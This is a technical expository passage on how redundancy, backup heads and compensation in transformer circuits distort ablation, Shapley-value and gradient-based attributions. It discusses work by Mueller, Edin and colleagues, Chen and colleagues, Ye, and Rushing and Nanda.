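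A fixed linear coupling permits a part-by-part account, but only for the task and the range of activity on which the coefficients were measured. The linear law holds only over a limited range of doses, and Wimsatt warns that approximation makes systems look more like aggregates than they are, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

### Sharing the credit

When parts interact, the standard way to divide the credit fairly among them is the Shapley value, from game theory. To compute it, we start with every part ablated, restore the parts one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it is restored. We then average each part's credit over all possible orders. With two parts, each gets the damage from removing it alone plus half of the non-additivity.

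The table applies this to the toy circuits from earlier, together with a circuit in which two independent parts each add 0.5.

| Circuit | First part: restored first / last | Second part: restored first / last | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Inhibited backup | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gate | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Independent parts | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
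| Counterweight | 1 / 0.3 | 0 / −0.7 | 0.65 and −0.35 |

The Shapley values are the same for four quite different circuits. Removing the first part doesn't change the output in the first two, but lowers it by 1 in the gate and by 0.5 in the circuit with independent parts, so the Shapley values can't predict the effect of even a single ablation. The inhibited backup also gets half the credit for the output, although it contributes nothing to it in the intact circuit.

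The counterweight's values are hard to interpret, although they look more informative. If we restore $x$ first, it gets its direct effect of 1, and the counterweight then gets −0.7. If we restore the counterweight first, it gets 0 because it has nothing to oppose, and $x$ then gets its total effect of 0.3. The direct and total effects are both meaningful, but the average of 0.65 measures neither. It also splits the interaction equally, even though the counterweight responds to $x$ and $x$ doesn't respond to the counterweight. For explaining the circuit, "$x$ adds 1 and $n$ cancels 70% of it" is shorter and more useful.

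### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have terms for some of what the Shapley values hide. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies them to neural networks, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. In both cases the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so a test that only removes her throw would not identify it as a cause.

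The duplicates are a case of overdetermination, and the inhibited backup is a case of preemption. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation can distinguish them because it allows what *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) calls partial interventions, which leave some variables undisturbed. Roughly, in Halpern's later version, $x$ is a cause if removing it changes the outcome while some of the other variables keep the values they actually had. This is the same operation as freezing, so the freezing test has a philosophical justification as well as a practical one. In the toy circuits, $x$ counts as a cause when the second part is an inhibited backup, but when the two parts are duplicates, only the pair together counts as a cause.

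Mueller classes both the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. That fits a head like 10.6 reasonably well, but not the MLP layers that erase less after an ablation, because a layer that works against the answer is not a second cause that could have produced it. Mueller also writes that in preemption, ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss only the second. If the backup were perfect, ablation would miss both. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring direct effects instead.

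Even if each component in a chain depends on the one before it, the last may hardly depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Similarly, in compensation, the backup's activity depends on the name mover and the answer depends on the backup's activity, but the answer may hardly depend on the name mover. Mueller cites a condition from Halpern under which such dependencies can be safely chained. The middle component has to lie on every path between the other two, and the first has to be able to bring about every state of the middle one. Single heads will rarely meet this condition because the residual stream provides a path around every head.

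Mueller advises keeping some local links anyway. An earlier study found a feature in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists, but it couldn't explain where the feature came from because it kept only components that affected the final prediction. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found detectors for single numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences.

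Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of the same effect usually add together.

### Attention scores that cover for each other

A year later, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) described a good candidate inside the attention mechanism, called attention self-repair. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.5 each and carry the same information. Deleting either score moves its weight to the other position, so the head's output stays the same unless both scores are deleted.

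Whether this case is overdetermination or compensation depends on what counts as a part. The two scores are duplicates, since removing one leaves the other unchanged, but the two positions' contributions to the output compensate, since removing one raises the other from half of the total to all of it. This illustrates Wimsatt's point that the same system can look different when it is divided into parts differently.

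It matters in practice because many methods for finding circuits use gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change to every part at once and so avoid thousands of ablations. With $s_j$ for the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ for how much the answer's logit would rise per unit of that weight, the gradient for the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

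If all the positions with substantial weight are equally useful, every sizeable term has $g_j - g_k = 0$ and the gradient nearly vanishes. Raising one position's score takes weight from others that are just as useful, so the gain and the loss cancel.

Edin and colleagues searched the most influential 1% of attention weights for such cases, where deleting the two largest scores together has a greater effect than the two separate deletions added up. They found them in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. To correct for this, they flatten the softmax when calculating gradients, so that less useful positions enter the sum and the terms stop cancelling. They also hold the normalisation fixed, and they halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. They halve it because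 an ordinary gradient counts that input twice, much as the two single ablations of the gate add up to twice the damage of the joint one.

On a benchmark covering four models and several tasks, the combined method averaged 2.13 on a score for how well the selected circuits preserve performance. The best earlier gradient method averaged 1.56, and random selection averaged 0.27. On a second score, the combined method did about as well as earlier methods. The softmax correction probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. In a separate test on input words, leaving it out usually changed the results much less than leaving out either of the other two corrections. On the name task in GPT-2, a slow method that patches one connection at a time scored 2.30, slightly above the combined method's 2.24.

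Edin and colleagues say the joint effect is the right one to estimate when the change being considered would alter both scores. If it would alter only one, the small individual effect is correct, and the "correction" to a joint effect overstates it.

### Finding all of a circuit

A circuit is faithful if it can do the task when the rest of the model is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything that matters for the task, so that removing it from the model destroys the ability. When two components duplicate each other, a circuit needs only one of them to be faithful but both to be complete.

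Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections into a component by how they combine. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER sums them. Noising, which damages one connection in a working model, finds AND gates and ADDERs but misses OR gates, because the other input is enough to activate them. Denoising, which restores one connection in a model running on the wrong prompt, finds OR gates and ADDERs but misses AND gates. Greedy methods, which delete connections one after another, keep only one input of each OR gate, and the order of deletion determines which one.

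Chen and colleagues therefore ran both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if it was found only by noising, OR if it was found only by denoising, and ADDER if it was found by both. They tested this approach on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less. Across 30 random starts of one search method on the name task, noising-only circuits of 5,000 connections differed from each other by about 510 more connections than the combined ones did.

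On the name task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate came from heads with different functions. For example, several induction heads fed one of the heads that steer the name movers away from "John", forming an OR gate. The name movers' own connections to the output formed an ADDER, as one would expect, since the logit is a sum. An OR gate in this sense therefore describes how a receiver combines its inputs, not the relation between a name mover and a backup that responds to it.

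The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps more than denoising, some ADDERs will be mislabeled as AND gates. Chen and colleagues make the two circuits the same size to avoid this, which seems reasonable but is an assumption. They acknowledge that the combined circuits are no more faithful than the old ones, so their benefit is mostly theoretical for now.

The rankings in Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising or denoising alone would miss some heads. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th of 144 under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Noising ranks all nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, but denoising ranks eight of them below 26th, some near the bottom.

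### When redundancy upsets a ranking

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, argues that redundancy can nearly invert an importance ranking. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each model's 20 components by the size of the gradient for their weights and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with an average correlation of 0.72 over nine training runs. For sorting, the average correlation was 0.27 over ten runs, and one run had a correlation of −0.18.

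Ye uses the name Gradient Bloats for components with large gradients and small ablation effects, which were mostly in the second layer. Removing one of them from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them all together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the single results predict, but that figure comes from dividing the joint loss by the average single loss. The fair comparison is with the sum of the single losses. Ye's counts add up to 35 such heads over the ten runs, or 3.5 per run. If we count only heads, the single losses sum to about 11 points per run, so the joint loss is perhaps four times that sum.

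That is still a big gap, but it varies between runs. In one run accuracy fell from 73% to zero, while in another the joint loss was 14 points, less than the sum of two average single losses of 9 points each. The measure may also exaggerate the gap, since it counts a sorted list as correct only if every number is right.

The gradient ranking may not be the one that was wrong. When Ye removed the top two components of each kind from the sorting models, removing the Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points, while removing the "Hidden Heroes", which have small gradients and large single effects, lowered it by 13.9. The gradient ranking therefore matched the group ablations better than the single ablations that Ye treats as the truth. The results also don't show that the Bloats respond to each other, and Bloats in the same layer can't do so.

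Ye found large gradients for redundant parts, while Edin and colleagues found gradients close to zero. Ye's gradients measure how sensitive the model's errors are to a component's weights, whereas those of Edin and colleagues measure the effect of changing an attention score. Redundancy doesn't produce one consistent pattern in gradients, and it doesn't in ablations either.

### Does partial compensation change which parts are found?

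Rushing and Nanda give a reason not to worry too much about compensation when looking for a circuit. The researcher only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and importance is very unevenly spread. If a few components have effects a hundred times larger than the rest, they still stand out when compensation hides 70% of those effects. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also reports uneven importance, with a few heads critical and most dispensable. But importance isn't always so concentrated. In one experiment the review describes, on a six-layer translation model, 17 of 48 heads caused substantial drops when removed.

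The reply is probably right for single heads on ordinary text, where compensation is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda list exceptions, including narrow tasks where compensation is complete or more than complete, and borderline components that get different amounts of it. The name task has both kinds of exception. Head 9.9 falls from first place under denoising to twelfth under noising, which keeps it in the circuit, as the reply predicts. But name mover 9.6 would count as harmful, because removing it raises the margin, and some of the backups drop out entirely. The reply also doesn't help with completeness. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they found by conditional ablation to the known circuit, a measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

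Mueller objects to accepting even a modest number of misses, because they may not be random. Some kinds of behaviour may have more backups than others, and a search by single ablations would then consistently miss those kinds. There is already some evidence of this. Heads that copy from the preceding token don't seem to be compensated for, while heads that copy names are, so single ablations will tend to make the name-copying heads look less important than the preceding-token heads.
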